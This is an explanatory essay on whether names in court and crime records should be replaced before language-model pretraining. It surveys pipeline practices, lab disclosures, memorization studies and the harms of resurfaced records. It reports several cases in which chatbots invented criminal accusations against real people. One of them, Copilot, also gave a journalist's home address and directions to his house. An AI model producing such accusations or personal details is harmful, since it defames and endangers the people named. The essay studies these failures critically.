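# Should names be replaced in court and crime text used to train language models?

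## The choice, and what training pipelines do with names now

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which short fragment of text, or token, is likely to come next. Its developer builds this ability in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer gathers a very large collection of text, called the corpus, splits it into tokens, and adjusts the model until it predicts the next token well. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its notice on model training that a model picks up the patterns of language this way and also "basic facts about the world". Some facts about the world are about people, and some of those come from the criminal courts, such as who stole, who gave evidence, and whom a jury acquitted.

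Criminal justice text (court decisions and filings, police and prison records, news reports about crimes and trials) usually names the people in it. A developer can remove or replace those names before pretraining, or leave them in. The choice is harder to revisit after training, because a trained model does not store its corpus as records that can be deleted individually. Whether to act depends on the harm that including names can cause, the law, how well software finds names, and what a model loses without them. It also depends on where the text comes from and what developers already do with it.

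### How the text gets in

Most of a modern corpus is web text, much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of repeated snapshots of the web. A typical example is FineWeb, an English corpus that anyone may download. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that filtering 96 Common Crawl snapshots produced 15 trillion tokens. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) puts FineWeb's current size at more than 18.5 trillion. If a court publishes its decisions on an open website, a crawler can collect them, so rulings can end up in a corpus without anyone selecting them. Nobody reads through a collection of that size.

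Some developers add court text on purpose. Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) assembled *Pile of Law* partly so that others could pretrain legal models on it. It contains about 256 gigabytes of already public English-language legal and administrative text from 35 sources, including court opinions and filings.

General web crawls collect news articles, which *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) treats as an ordinary ingredient of training data. They also collect encyclopedias, where the article on a notorious murder names the killer and usually the victim. Arrest-photo sites republish police booking photographs with a name and a charge, often before any trial. These sites are on the open web, so a crawler collects them unless the developer has put them on a block list.

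The large laboratories confirm in general terms that they train on legal text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which European Union law requires, lists "legal and government resources" among the most relevant kinds of website crawled between about March 2013 and May 2026. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, also lists legal and government websites. Neither company names a court, so outsiders cannot tell from these summaries whether the legal text includes statutes, criminal rulings or both, or in what proportions.

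### One defendant and the people around her

Tessa Marrowby is an invented defendant. In 2014, when she was a 23-year-old pharmacy assistant, a court fined her for theft. She appealed, and the appeal ruling gives her full name. A local newspaper published one article about the case, and 12 websites copied it. Years later, a court expunged (legally erased or sealed) her record.

Expungement changes the official record, but it does not by itself remove copies of a newspaper article from the web, and it cannot reach an archive that stored the page earlier. Developers use such archives to train language models. FineWeb-2, the multilingual counterpart to FineWeb, is built from snapshots taken between the summer of 2013 and April 2024, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a language model that uses it. A page that was online in 2015 and removed in 2018 can therefore still appear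 in the training data of a model released next year.

The number of copies also matters. Wei and colleagues planted texts in a training corpus, including European Court of Human Rights cases with biographical details of the people involved, and varied the number of copies from 0 to 256. Their models memorized a text better the more often it occurred relative to the size of the corpus. Marrowby's 12 copied articles are therefore probably a bigger problem than her one ruling.

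Her ruling also names the judges, the lawyers on both sides, the pharmacy manager who testified, and perhaps the police officer who took the statements. Other cases involve a victim, a child, or a defendant whom the court acquitted. These people have very different claims to protection. A judge signs a ruling as a public official. Henderson and colleagues say that the name and office address of an attorney who files a brief identify a person but are not sensitive. But most victims and witnesses did not choose to be involved. If the court acquits a defendant, the text still puts their name beside the charge, and a model that learns to associate the two may not learn the verdict.

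Software that looks only for names finds all of these people, whatever their role. Whether to "remove names" is therefore several questions, one for each role a person can have in a case.

### Four things a developer can do

Suppose the ruling contains the sentence in the first row below. The other rows give the same sentence after each treatment.

| Treatment | Text that goes into the corpus |
|---|---|
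| Keep the names | Colin Straithe testified that Tessa Marrowby, 23, took the goods. |
| Replace them with labels | Witness 1 testified that Defendant A, 23, took the goods. |
| Replace them with surrogate names | Peter Vanholm testified that Hannah Corvill, 23, took the goods. |
| Redact them | [name] testified that [name], 23, took the goods. |
| Drop the document | (nothing) |

Keeping the names costs nothing and is what happens if nobody decides otherwise.

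Replacing names with labels or surrogate names (invented but realistic ones) is called pseudonymization. It works only if the software is consistent within a document. If Marrowby becomes Hannah Corvill on the first page, the same replacement must apply on the twentieth, even where the judge writes only the surname. Surrogate names keep the text looking like ordinary prose, but they also create sentences that accuse an invented person, or a real person who happens to have that name.

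Redaction replaces each name with a blank or a uniform marker. In the redacted row above, the reader can tell the accuser from the accused only by their places in the sentence. The missing names make a long ruling with four witnesses harder to follow.

Filtering, which drops the whole document, is the most thorough of the four options for the person concerned, but it removes the most other material. Dropping a judgment that names Marrowby also drops the court's reasoning about what counts as theft.

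Every row but the last still includes the person's age, 23. Age is a quasi-identifier, a detail that identifies a person only in combination with others. In a small town, "23, pharmacy assistant, fined for theft in 2014" may be enough to identify someone. Anonymization means changing a text so that nobody can reasonably work out who the person is. Replacing the name helps, but often doesn't achieve this.

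### What open corpora remove

In 2022, training pipelines usually did nothing about names. Henderson and colleagues compared the filters that developers had described for five major pretraining datasets and models: CCNet, C4, GPT-3, Gopher and The Pile. Their comparison listed no filter for potentially sensitive information, such as a person's name, date of birth or identity number, for any of the five. All five removed duplicates, four screened for quality, with rules such as a minimum word count or with a trained classifier, and three had some measure against toxic content. Henderson and colleagues proposed adding privacy filters based on rules that courts use.

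FineWeb goes slightly further. For the public release, its makers anonymized e-mail addresses and public IP addresses, the numbers that identify a device on the internet. *The FineWeb Datasets* lists no step for names. *EngGPT2* records that FineWeb-2 masks the same two kinds of address, that names and phone numbers may remain, and that people can fill in a form to ask for removal.

Pipelines probably target those two because they are easy to find. An e-mail address has an @ in the middle and a domain at the end, so a short search pattern (programmers call it a regular expression) catches nearly every one with very little computing per page. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a survey of the contents of large corpora, counted e-mail addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses because they have fairly standard formats. It left out many other kinds of personal information, which no such pattern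 describes. Names have no standard format. "Grant", "Will" and "Rose" are names in some sentences and ordinary words in others, and telling them apart takes software that uses the context.

An appeal ruling about a theft from a pharmacy is unlikely to contain the defendant's e-mail address and will hardly ever contain an IP address. FineWeb's privacy step would therefore leave both Marrowby's ruling and the newspaper article unchanged. The step is useful for protecting against a model that gives out contact details, but it has almost nothing to do with criminal records.

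Deduplication helps her more, though developers remove duplicate pages mainly because repetition wastes computation and makes a model more likely to recite its training text. If the process recognizes the 12 copies of the article as the same text, it may keep only one. It may also miss several, because each website adds its own menus and headlines. Either way, at least one copy and the ruling will remain, so her name will still be in the corpus.

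Other teams also use FineWeb's processing methods. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* describes processing a Common Crawl snapshot with the same software, datatrove, and similar steps to obtain about 200 billion tokens. A team that follows FineWeb's steps will not remove names unless it adds that step itself.

### What the large laboratories disclose

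The companies with the most widely used models do not release their training corpora, so the evidence comes from the companies' own descriptions. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, explain that the summaries should help people exercise their rights, including data protection rights.

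The official form is badly suited to that purpose where names are concerned. Its section on data processing has a field for text-mining opt-outs, a field for illegal content and an optional box for anything else, but no field for personal data. A provider can complete the whole form without mentioning names, so a summary that doesn't mention them is only weak evidence that the provider does nothing about them.

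A good grade for a summary also isn't evidence that a developer replaced names. *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026), an index from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, lists 80 summaries, up from the five that Blankvoort and colleagues could find in January, and 46 models that seem to need a summary but lack one. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 5 get grades between C+ and D+, while Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, and the models of the company Pleias get an A or A+. The grades measure how clear and usable each summary is, so a developer could earn an A by explaining plainly that it left every name in place.

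OpenAI gives the most detailed description of a step for handling names. According to its overview of privacy measures (OpenAI, 2025), the company first excludes spam, illegal material and known aggregators of personal data, then removes duplicates, including duplicated personal data. Before turning the remaining text into tokens, it runs its own tool to detect and mask personal information such as names, phone numbers and e-mail addresses. The tool is supposed to distinguish public from private context, so that it keeps a famous scientist's biography but masks a private individual's contact details.

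The first step might remove Marrowby's documents from an arrest-photo site, which looks like an aggregator of personal data, although the overview doesn't name any sites. Her local newspaper and the court's website are not aggregators, so they would stay. Deduplication would then remove some of the copies. After that, the outcome for Marrowby depends on whether the tool used in the last step treats a person named in a published court ruling as public or private.

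OpenAI's more recent documents give much less detail. The summary for GPT-6 Astra has one sentence on the matter, which appears under both publicly available datasets and user data: "We use advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information from training data." The system card released with GPT-5.6 contains the same sentence. The Astra summary's section on OpenAI's own crawler, which covers legal and government resources, mentions filtering for quality, for safety and against websites known for copyright infringement, but not for personal information. This omission may only reflect how the form was filled in, since the quoted sentence refers to training data in general. The summary doesn't state how many names the filter removes or whether court rulings get any special treatment.

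OpenAI's other statements suggest that "reduce" is the right word. Its consumer privacy page promises to remove personal identifiers from training sets "wherever possible". An OpenAI help article says that models may learn from personal information how names function in language, and may learn to recognize public figures. Models could learn neither from a corpus without names, so OpenAI is evidently not trying to remove them all.

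**Google** describes no step for names. Its summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family, dated 2 July 2026, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* both list deduplication, respect for robots.txt (a file that tells crawlers what to leave alone on a website), safety filtering and quality filtering. Filtering may remove pornographic and violent content and child sexual abuse material, among other things. A filter against violent content could by chance remove some crime reports, along with the names in them, but it would not remove a ruling about a fine for theft. Google's *Generative AI and Privacy policy recommendations* says that cleaning the data and deleting duplicates makes a model less likely to show personal data in its answers, but it doesn't specify what "cleaning" covers.

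Anthropic's training notice states that its training data will incidentally contain personal information, such as names, contact details and work or biographical details. According to the notice, Anthropic prepares the data by removing repeated portions, converting text to tokens and randomizing certain sequences. These steps can make a model less likely to reproduce what it was trained on, but none of them removes names. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), written for Claude Opus 5, confirms the use of Common Crawl and does not mention filtering personal data. The June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 mentions "deduplication and classification" without saying what the classifiers detect.

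The company's crawler skips password-protected pages and obeys robots.txt. These rules protect material that somebody has tried to restrict, so they don't protect rulings that a court publishes openly.

American disclosure law has revealed little so far. A California law on training-data transparency took effect at the start of 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reviewed the first filings and found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identifies the specific datasets used to train its models. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* does acknowledge that some of the data may include personal information despite steps to limit it.

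OpenAI reports that it masks private people's names before training, while Google and Anthropic describe no such step. This is not enough to rank their models by how much they have learned about Marrowby. Google and Anthropic may do more than they publish, and OpenAI's masking may work less well on court rulings than on the text it was built for. Someone who has to judge a pipeline should ask the developer specifically about names in court text, because "we filter personal information" is also true of FineWeb, which doesn't mask names.

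### The detector that OpenAI released

On 22 April 2026 OpenAI published a version of its masking tool, Privacy Filter, that anyone may download, use commercially and retrain. It is a name detector, software that marks people's names in a text, though it also marks other things. In the model card, OpenAI (2026) lists preparing training corpora among the intended uses. Developers outside the large laboratories therefore no longer need to build a detector from scratch to find names in context.

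OpenAI built Privacy Filter from a small language model by replacing the part that predicts the next token with a part that classifies existing tokens. The model estimates how likely each token is to belong to each of eight categories: private persons, addresses, e-mail addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It also estimates whether the token begins, continues or ends a marked stretch of text, or stands alone. Eight categories with four positions each, plus one label for ordinary text, make 33 possible labels per token. A second procedure then searches for the most plausible sequence of labels, so that "Tessa" and "Marrowby" are marked as one name.

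The user can tune that second procedure to raise the detection rate, the share of real name mentions that the software finds, but the software then marks more words that are not names. The user can also choose the opposite trade-off. The model can process up to 128,000 tokens at once, enough for nearly any appeal ruling, and is small enough to run on a laptop.

The developer decides what happens to a name once the software has marked it. The model card mentions masking, removal, replacement and pseudonymization, so the detector works with every treatment in the table above except leaving the names in. By default, it redacts names. In the sample e-mail that OpenAI published with the release, the same placeholder for a private person replaces both the recipient, Jordan, and the sender, Maya Chen. This does no harm in a two-person e-mail, but in a ruling it would give Marrowby and the manager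 who testified against her the same label. A developer who wants consistent labels or surrogate names has to write the code for them separately.

The word "private" poses a harder problem. OpenAI wants the tool to preserve public information and mask information about private individuals. Marrowby's name in the appeal ruling fits both descriptions, because a court published it and she is a pharmacy assistant whom nobody outside her town has heard of. The model card defines the category as the name of a private person, which points towards masking her, but it has no rule for defendants, victims or witnesses. It also warns that the model sometimes masks public entities by mistake and misses uncommon names. The tool has no category for her age or job. By design, it focuses on direct identifiers and often leaves the surrounding context in place.

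OpenAI says Privacy Filter is not an anonymization tool, and for legal text it advises human review and testing on the user's own documents. Nobody can review trillions of tokens by hand, so in pretraining that advice can only mean checking a sample, preferably one drawn from court rulings and crime reports rather than the web at large. Users also cannot instruct the model at run time to mask witnesses' names but keep judges' names, because the label policy is fixed in training. Changing it requires further training on examples marked up under the new policy, so someone must first decide which of the people in Marrowby's ruling should keep their names.

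## The harm: old records that resurface and false accusations

A language model trained on criminal justice text can harm the people it names in two ways. It may bring up a true conviction that others had forgotten, or it may connect someone with a crime that another person committed or that never happened. Replacing names removes the link between a person and a true conviction from the corpus, but a false accusation may have no source there to edit.

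### A true record that outlives its purpose

Criminal courts mostly work in public, but an ordinary conviction used to be hard to find. A stranger checking whether Tessa Marrowby had ever stolen anything would have had to guess which court to visit and ask a clerk for the file. Lawyers call this accidental protection "practical obscurity". The phrase came from the US government's lawyers, and the Supreme Court's *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989) made it well known.

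A CBS correspondent and a press-freedom group asked the FBI for the criminal records of four members of a Pennsylvania family whose company a state commission had described as dominated by organized crime. The FBI kept "rap sheets", summaries of one person's arrests, charges, convictions and sentences, on more than 24 million people. It released the records of three of the men after they died, but refused to release the fourth man's. The journalists argued that the events on a rap sheet were already public, so he had almost no privacy left.

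No justice accepted this. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the Court, saw "a vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses and police stations might turn up and a computerized summary kept in one place. He noted that 47 states restricted access to such summaries even though the individual events were on public record. He added that under the common law, the passage of time could help make a known fact private again.

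A language model that has learned about Marrowby's conviction resembles the rap sheet more than the courthouse file. Someone can type her name and learn about the theft without knowing where she lived or that there was ever a case. The comparison is inexact because the FBI compiled its summaries on purpose and indexed them by person, whereas a model learns some names and misses most others, depending largely on how often they appear. Search engines had also made many old records easier to find before chatbots existed.

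Pretraining therefore adds harm to the extent that a model can state, without searching, what a web search would not find. It adds almost none for a notorious murderer with an encyclopedia article. It adds the most for someone like Marrowby after the newspaper has deleted its article and the court has sealed her record. A search then finds nothing, but a model trained on an archived copy may still produce the conviction.

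The decision interprets the Freedom of Information Act, which governs what federal agencies must release, so it does not bind developers. Stevens noted that whether a person can sue over a publication is a separate question. He cited an earlier case in which the Court had barred a state from penalizing someone for publishing a dead rape victim's name taken from public records.

Stevens's reasoning is still useful for designing a pipeline. He wrote that the identities of the people on rap sheets are irrelevant to the public's understanding of law enforcement. Names are also irrelevant to much of what a court ruling teaches. A model can learn what counts as theft just as well from a ruling about "Defendant A" as from one about Tessa Marrowby, which is an argument for replacing her name rather than dropping the document. The argument is much weaker when the defendant is a minister on trial for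 bribery, because the public needs to know who the minister is.

Stevens also discussed an earlier dispute over disciplinary summaries at the Air Force Academy. Even with the names blacked out, former classmates might recognize a cadet from the other details. Old neighbors could likewise recognize Marrowby from "23, pharmacy assistant".

### What a known record costs

The harm of a criminal record is easiest to measure in hiring. The sociologist Devah Pager ran the best-known field experiment on this in Milwaukee in 2001 and published it as *The Mark of a Criminal Record* (2003). She sent pairs of young men to apply for real entry-level jobs with 350 employers. The men in each pair were of the same race and presented similar education and work experience, but one reported a felony drug conviction and 18 months in prison. They took turns playing the applicant with the record, so that differences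 in charm or looks would not distort the result. Pager counted the callbacks for applicants with and without a record.

| Applicants | Callbacks without a record | Callbacks with a record |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 34% | 17% |
| Black men | 14% | 5% |

Reporting a conviction halved the white applicants' chances of a callback and cut the black applicants' chances by almost two thirds. White men who reported a conviction still got slightly more callbacks than black men who had none.

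These figures probably overstate what would happen to Marrowby. A recent prison sentence for dealing cocaine is much more serious than an old fine for theft. Pager's applicants also disclosed the conviction themselves, so she did not test what an employer does after reading about it in a chatbot's answer. Her experiment does show that many employers who learn of a record act on it at the first stage of hiring, before the applicant has had much chance to explain.

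*Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (2020), by J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr, examines the opposite change, in which a record disappears from official view. It uses Michigan state data to follow people whose convictions the courts had set aside. Within a year, their wages were more than 22% higher than their earlier wage trend would have predicted, mainly because unemployed people found jobs and people with very little work found steadier or better-paid positions. Their rates of later crime were also very low, which weakens the objection that employers need to know about past convictions.

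Some of that rise may reflect timing, since people about to look for a better job have a good reason to apply for expungement then. Any such effect also depends on employers not finding the conviction elsewhere. If a chatbot mentions it without being asked about it, the court's order loses some of its value. No one can yet measure that loss, because neither Pager nor Prescott and Starr studied language models.

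Prescott and Starr also found that only 6.5% of the people who qualified for expungement obtained it within five years of becoming eligible. Michigan at that time required a person to apply and persuade a judge. A developer who removed only the names on expunged records would therefore miss most of the people the legislature thought deserved a fresh start.

Replacing names therefore addresses the cause of a resurfaced record. If neither the ruling nor any copy of the article in the training data names Marrowby, the model cannot learn the conviction as a fact about her. It can still report the conviction if it finds a copy that names her through a web search, and someone who already knows her may recognize her from the rest of the text.

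### How a model accuses the wrong person

False accusations are harder to trace. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) attributes them to how models predict text. When a name is common in the training data, as Richard Nixon's is, the likely answer to a question about the person's crimes is usually true. For a rare name, the model relies on looser statistical associations.

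An older version of ChatGPT produced the false claim that a court had found Lemley liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Lemley is a law professor who has written about trade secrets, and he and his co-authors suspect that the model turned the topic of his articles into an accusation. They also point out that false reports of this kind read just like true ones and can even include invented quotations attributed to real newspapers.

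A person can be wrongly linked to a crime for several reasons. The person may have written about the crime or testified about it. Two people may share a name. A product that looks things up may fetch a page and misread it. Or the person may have no connection to the crime, and the model has completed a familiar kind of story.

The cases that reach the public are a skewed sample. American defamation law requires a false statement, so a person whose real conviction has resurfaced has no defamation claim, and has good reason not to draw attention to the conviction. Almost everyone who complains publicly is therefore innocent, and developers can infer very little from the number of lawsuits over invented crimes about how often real ones resurface.

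### The court reporter

Martin Bernklau is a German journalist who covered trials for many years. When asked who he was, Microsoft's Copilot described a 54-year-old man of that name who had confessed to abusing children, as heise online reported in *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*. It also said he had escaped from a psychiatric institution and cheated widows. These descriptions were of defendants in trials he had reported on. Copilot then gave his full address and telephone number and, on request, directions to his home.

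Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but the authorities rejected it because they could not identify a human author. After a Bavarian data protection official contacted Microsoft, the accusations disappeared for a few days and then came back.

heise online infers that the system confused the reporter with the people he reported on. This is very plausible, since the crimes in the answers all came from his own articles, but it remains an inference. It also leaves open where the confusion happened. Copilot can draw on what its model learned in training and on web pages that it fetches when somebody asks a question. If it misread his articles after fetching them, no change to the corpus would have prevented the answer, because the articles would still have been on the web.

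If the confusion arose in training, the outcome would depend on which names the pipeline replaced. German newspapers often don't print a defendant's full name, so the reporter's byline may be the only full name in the article. A pipeline that hides defendants' names but keeps those of professionals would create the same situation in every trial report it processed. In an invented example, the text might then read "By Oskar Lindholt. Defendant A, 54, confessed to abusing two children", and the reporter would be the only named person the model could link to the crime.

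Protecting only defendants could therefore make this error more common. Giving the defendant a surrogate name should help, because the text then names someone else as the accused. Removing the byline should help more. Both suggestions are inferred from one case, but bylines usually appear in predictable places, so they would be easy to remove.

A pending American lawsuit may involve a similar mix-up. James Keene is a former FBI operative whose story Apple TV dramatized in the series *Black Bird*. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarizes his allegations about AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows with its search results. Keene alleges that in May 2025 one of them described him as serving life without parole, "according to Wikipedia", although the Wikipedia article did not say this. He alleges that another, in June 2026, described him as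 serving that sentence in Butner, North Carolina.

No court has decided whether these allegations are true, and Google had not answered the amended complaint as of mid-October. The series is about how Keene befriended a fellow prisoner who was serving a life sentence, so most pages about one man are also about the other. It seems most likely that Google's system confused the two men. If it did so while summarizing search results, replacing names in the training data would have made no difference. Few replacement policies would have covered Keene's name anyway, because he is the hero of a television series.

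### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the *Complaint* (2025) that noyb, an Austrian data protection organization, filed on his behalf, the answer described a man convicted of murdering two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and of trying to kill the third. According to the answer, the bodies lay in a pond near the family's home in Trondheim, and he was sentenced to 21 years. Holmen has never been accused of a crime, but he does come from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap between the two boys in the answer was close to the gap between two of his own.

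The cause is unknown, and there is no equivalent of Bernklau's articles here. noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing linking Holmen's name to a murder case, as The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*. That makes a namesake or a misread news story less likely, although the search did not cover the whole web.

The Decoder also tried to reproduce the answer with ChatGPT, Mistral, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude, and failed with all five. These failures don't disprove noyb's account, because chatbots can answer the same question differently each time and companies replace the models behind them. A bigger gap in the evidence is that noyb published only a screenshot of the accusation, although Holmen had asked about his brother and other matters earlier in the same chat. Those messages might have supplied some of the true details or pushed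 the model towards a dark story. noyb says that ChatGPT's memory of previous chats was off and that other accounts produced the same false answer, but it has not published evidence for the second claim.

If noyb's archive search was thorough, no crime report named Holmen, so pseudonymizing every crime report in the corpus would not have altered any text about him. The model would still have learned from those reports how a story about a family murder in Norway usually goes. Masking private people's names in all text, as OpenAI says it does, might have kept the model from learning his home town and the number of his children, if those details came from the training text. The answer would then have been less convincing and less frightening, but it could still have called him a murderer.

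ChatGPT no longer gives the false answer. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, citing noyb, attributes this to the chatbot now searching the web for the name. noyb suspects that whatever led to the accusation is still in the training data. noyb's own archive search gives little support to that suspicion, unless noyb means the general pattern of such stories rather than anything about Holmen.

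The complaint has moved slowly. noyb filed it with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025, alleging a breach of the European rule that personal data must be accurate. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model. noyb argued that Norway could handle the case itself because OpenAI's Dublin office was too small to make the real decisions, but the case went to Ireland. Jansen confirmed in October 2026, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, that Ireland's Data Protection Commission was dealing with it. noyb still listed the case as pending 20 months after filing, and the last event in its log is an update from the Irish regulator on 30 June 2025.

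### Two American defamation suits

Mark Walters, who hosts a nationally syndicated radio show about gun rights, brought what appears to be the first defamation lawsuit over a chatbot's output. The cause of that output is better documented than in Holmen's case because the court record includes the chat log. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), which is one party's version but cites the log line by line.

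On 3 May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had just filed against Washington's attorney general. He first pasted in passages from the complaint and got an accurate summary. In a second chat he pasted only a web link. That version of ChatGPT had no internet access, and it first replied that it could not open documents. Riehl entered the link again, and ChatGPT produced a summary of a different lawsuit, about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer. When he repeated the request once more, ChatGPT named the treasurer as Mark Walters.

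The real complaint cannot have been in the training data. The model Riehl used had little knowledge of anything after 2021, and the foundation filed the suit on the day of the chat. No one had accused Walters of embezzlement. Riehl asked the model about a document it did not have, and it generated a plausible one. OpenAI does not explain why Walters's name came up, but its brief describes him as a semi-official spokesperson for the foundation. Ordinary articles and radio listings would have mentioned the two together often enough for the model to link them. Riehl and Walters entered the same words the next day and could not reproduce the error.

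Replacing names in criminal justice text would not have prevented this. There was no such text about Walters, and the model probably produced his name because of an association it learned from text about his public work, which few developers would want to pseudonymize.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that she found a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. She also found that Walters had not shown that Riehl believed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). Both findings depend on who the reader was, and they would be much harder to make about an employer who asks a chatbot about a stranger and has no court filing to compare with the answer.

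Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, got further against Google when a Delaware court refused on 24 July to dismiss his claim (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). He lists 22 outputs from Google's AI products between August and October 2025. They included claims that he had been convicted of assault in 2001, had been convicted of violating a restraining order, and had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Two involved an ex-wife who does not exist. Google did not argue that any of it was true. Its spokesperson had said that the issues mostly concerned errors in its older chatbot, Bard, which it had addressed in 2023 (PPC Land, *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*), but all 22 outputs are later than that.

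The ruling does not establish what caused the false statements. At this stage of a case, a Delaware judge must treat the plaintiff's allegations as true and ask only whether he could possibly win. Adams distinguished the Walters case mainly on that ground, since Cason had ruled after both sides had exchanged evidence. Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately engineered its AI to damage him, and that it gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. He bases both allegations on the chatbot's own answers. The answers of a chatbot that invents convictions are poor evidence of how it was designed, and Adams let the claims stand only because she could not yet exclude them.

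Google's AI seems most likely to have invented the accusations against Starbuck. He alleges that it made up the sources it cited, and the accusations vary so much from one day to the next that a single misread document could hardly explain them. Another man of the same name might have a real conviction from 2001, though nothing in the opinion suggests it. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) notes that Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a chatbot's false claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol, and later dropped that case. Several of the Google outputs also placed him at the Capitol, so two companies' products made the same accusation. His political activism may make any model likely to produce it, and replacing names in court rulings would not weaken that kind of association. Evidence from Google could still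 change these conclusions if the case continues.

### Shared names

The false accusations that replacing names could most clearly prevent are those that confuse people who share a name. Nobody has shown that such confusion caused any of the errors described above, though The Decoder counts it among the common causes. The problem is older than language models, since Stevens remarked in 1989 that the FBI's rap sheets sometimes contained information about other people with similar names.

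Suppose a second Tessa Marrowby, a teacher in another town, has never been in court. The only Tessa Marrowby in the corpus is the one who stole from a pharmacy, so a model asked about the teacher may bring up the theft. Unlike the false answer about Holmen, this one has a source, which is a true statement about someone else. A pipeline that changes the name to "Defendant A" in the ruling and the newspaper article protects both women.

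Surrogate names protect the two Marrowbys, but if the replacement is "Hannah Corvill", a real person with that name may be falsely accused instead. The risk is greater if the software uses the same surrogate in all 12 copies of the newspaper article, because models memorize text better the more often it is repeated. Using a different surrogate in each copy would attach the false accusation to 12 names, but each would appear in only one copy. A label such as "Defendant A" would avoid falsely accusing anyone.

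## How models learn to link a name to a crime

If a chatbot mentions Tessa Marrowby's theft without searching the web, it must be using knowledge in its weights. Weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and a large model has billions of them. Whether the model produces "theft" when someone types Marrowby's name depends on how often, and in what form, the training text mentioned her and the theft together.

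### From predicted words to a stored fact

Suppose the newspaper article begins, "Tessa Marrowby stole from the pharmacy where she worked." When training reaches this sentence, the software repeats the same steps for each token:

1. The model takes the words so far, "Tessa Marrowby", and assigns a probability to every token that could come next.
2. The software checks which token does come next, "stole", and computes the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to that token.
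3. It works out, for each parameter, which direction of change would reduce the loss.
4. It moves each parameter a very small distance in that direction.

If the model at first gives "stole" a probability of 1 in 1,000, the loss is 6.9. Raising the probability to 1 in 2 would lower the loss to 0.7. The model can make part of that improvement without learning anything about Marrowby, because many news reports start with a full name followed by a verb about a crime or an accident, and it can learn this pattern from other articles. The rest has to come from the name, because nothing else before "stole" distinguishes this article from one about a Tessa who won a cake competition. Training therefore links the name to the crime by strengthening whatever makes the model predict "stole" after this name.

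One article strengthens the link between a name and a crime very little. The models in the *Hubble* experiment processed 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens before each adjustment to their parameters, so an article is a small part of the roughly two million tokens that determine the adjustment. Training on millions of later texts that never mention Marrowby then changes those parameters further and can undo the article's effect. A second copy of the article changes the parameters in the same direction as the first, which is why the number of copies matters so much.

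*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured how much training text models reproduce word for word. The amount grew with the size of the model, the number of copies of the text in the corpus and the length of the passage in the prompt. All three relationships were roughly log-linear, meaning that each time one of these factors doubled, the amount reproduced rose by about the same increment.

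*Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes memorization from association. A model has memorized something if a passage from the training data, such as the first half of the newspaper article, can prompt the model to produce it. It associates two things if a prompt containing one produces the other, and the person who writes the prompt has seen neither the training data nor the answer. An employer who types "Tessa Marrowby" into a chatbot is in this situation.

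### The Hubble experiment

*Hubble* tests both situations and is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on Marrowby's problem. Wei and colleagues trained eight models, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text, with or without planted texts. They chose at random whether to insert each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed web pages that overlapped with the longer planted texts, to keep the counts accurate. Because the number of copies was random, any difference between texts planted once and texts planted 16 times must come from the number of copies or from chance.

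Two kinds of planted text concern people. The first consists of invented biographies in a fixed form, each with a name, nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, email address, occupation and identity number. The second comes from cases at the European Court of Human Rights.

For the biographies, Wei and colleagues varied how much the questioner already knew. The easiest prompt contained the whole biography except for one fact. Harder prompts contained only the text before that fact, then only the name and nationality, and finally only the name. The model either chose between candidate answers or had to write the answer itself, which was harder.

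The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens came close to 100% accuracy at just 16 copies when the prompt gave the most context, but accuracy was much lower when it gave only the name. When the prompt gave little context, facts from late in a biography were generally harder to extract than facts from the beginning, probably because the prompt then looked less like the training text.

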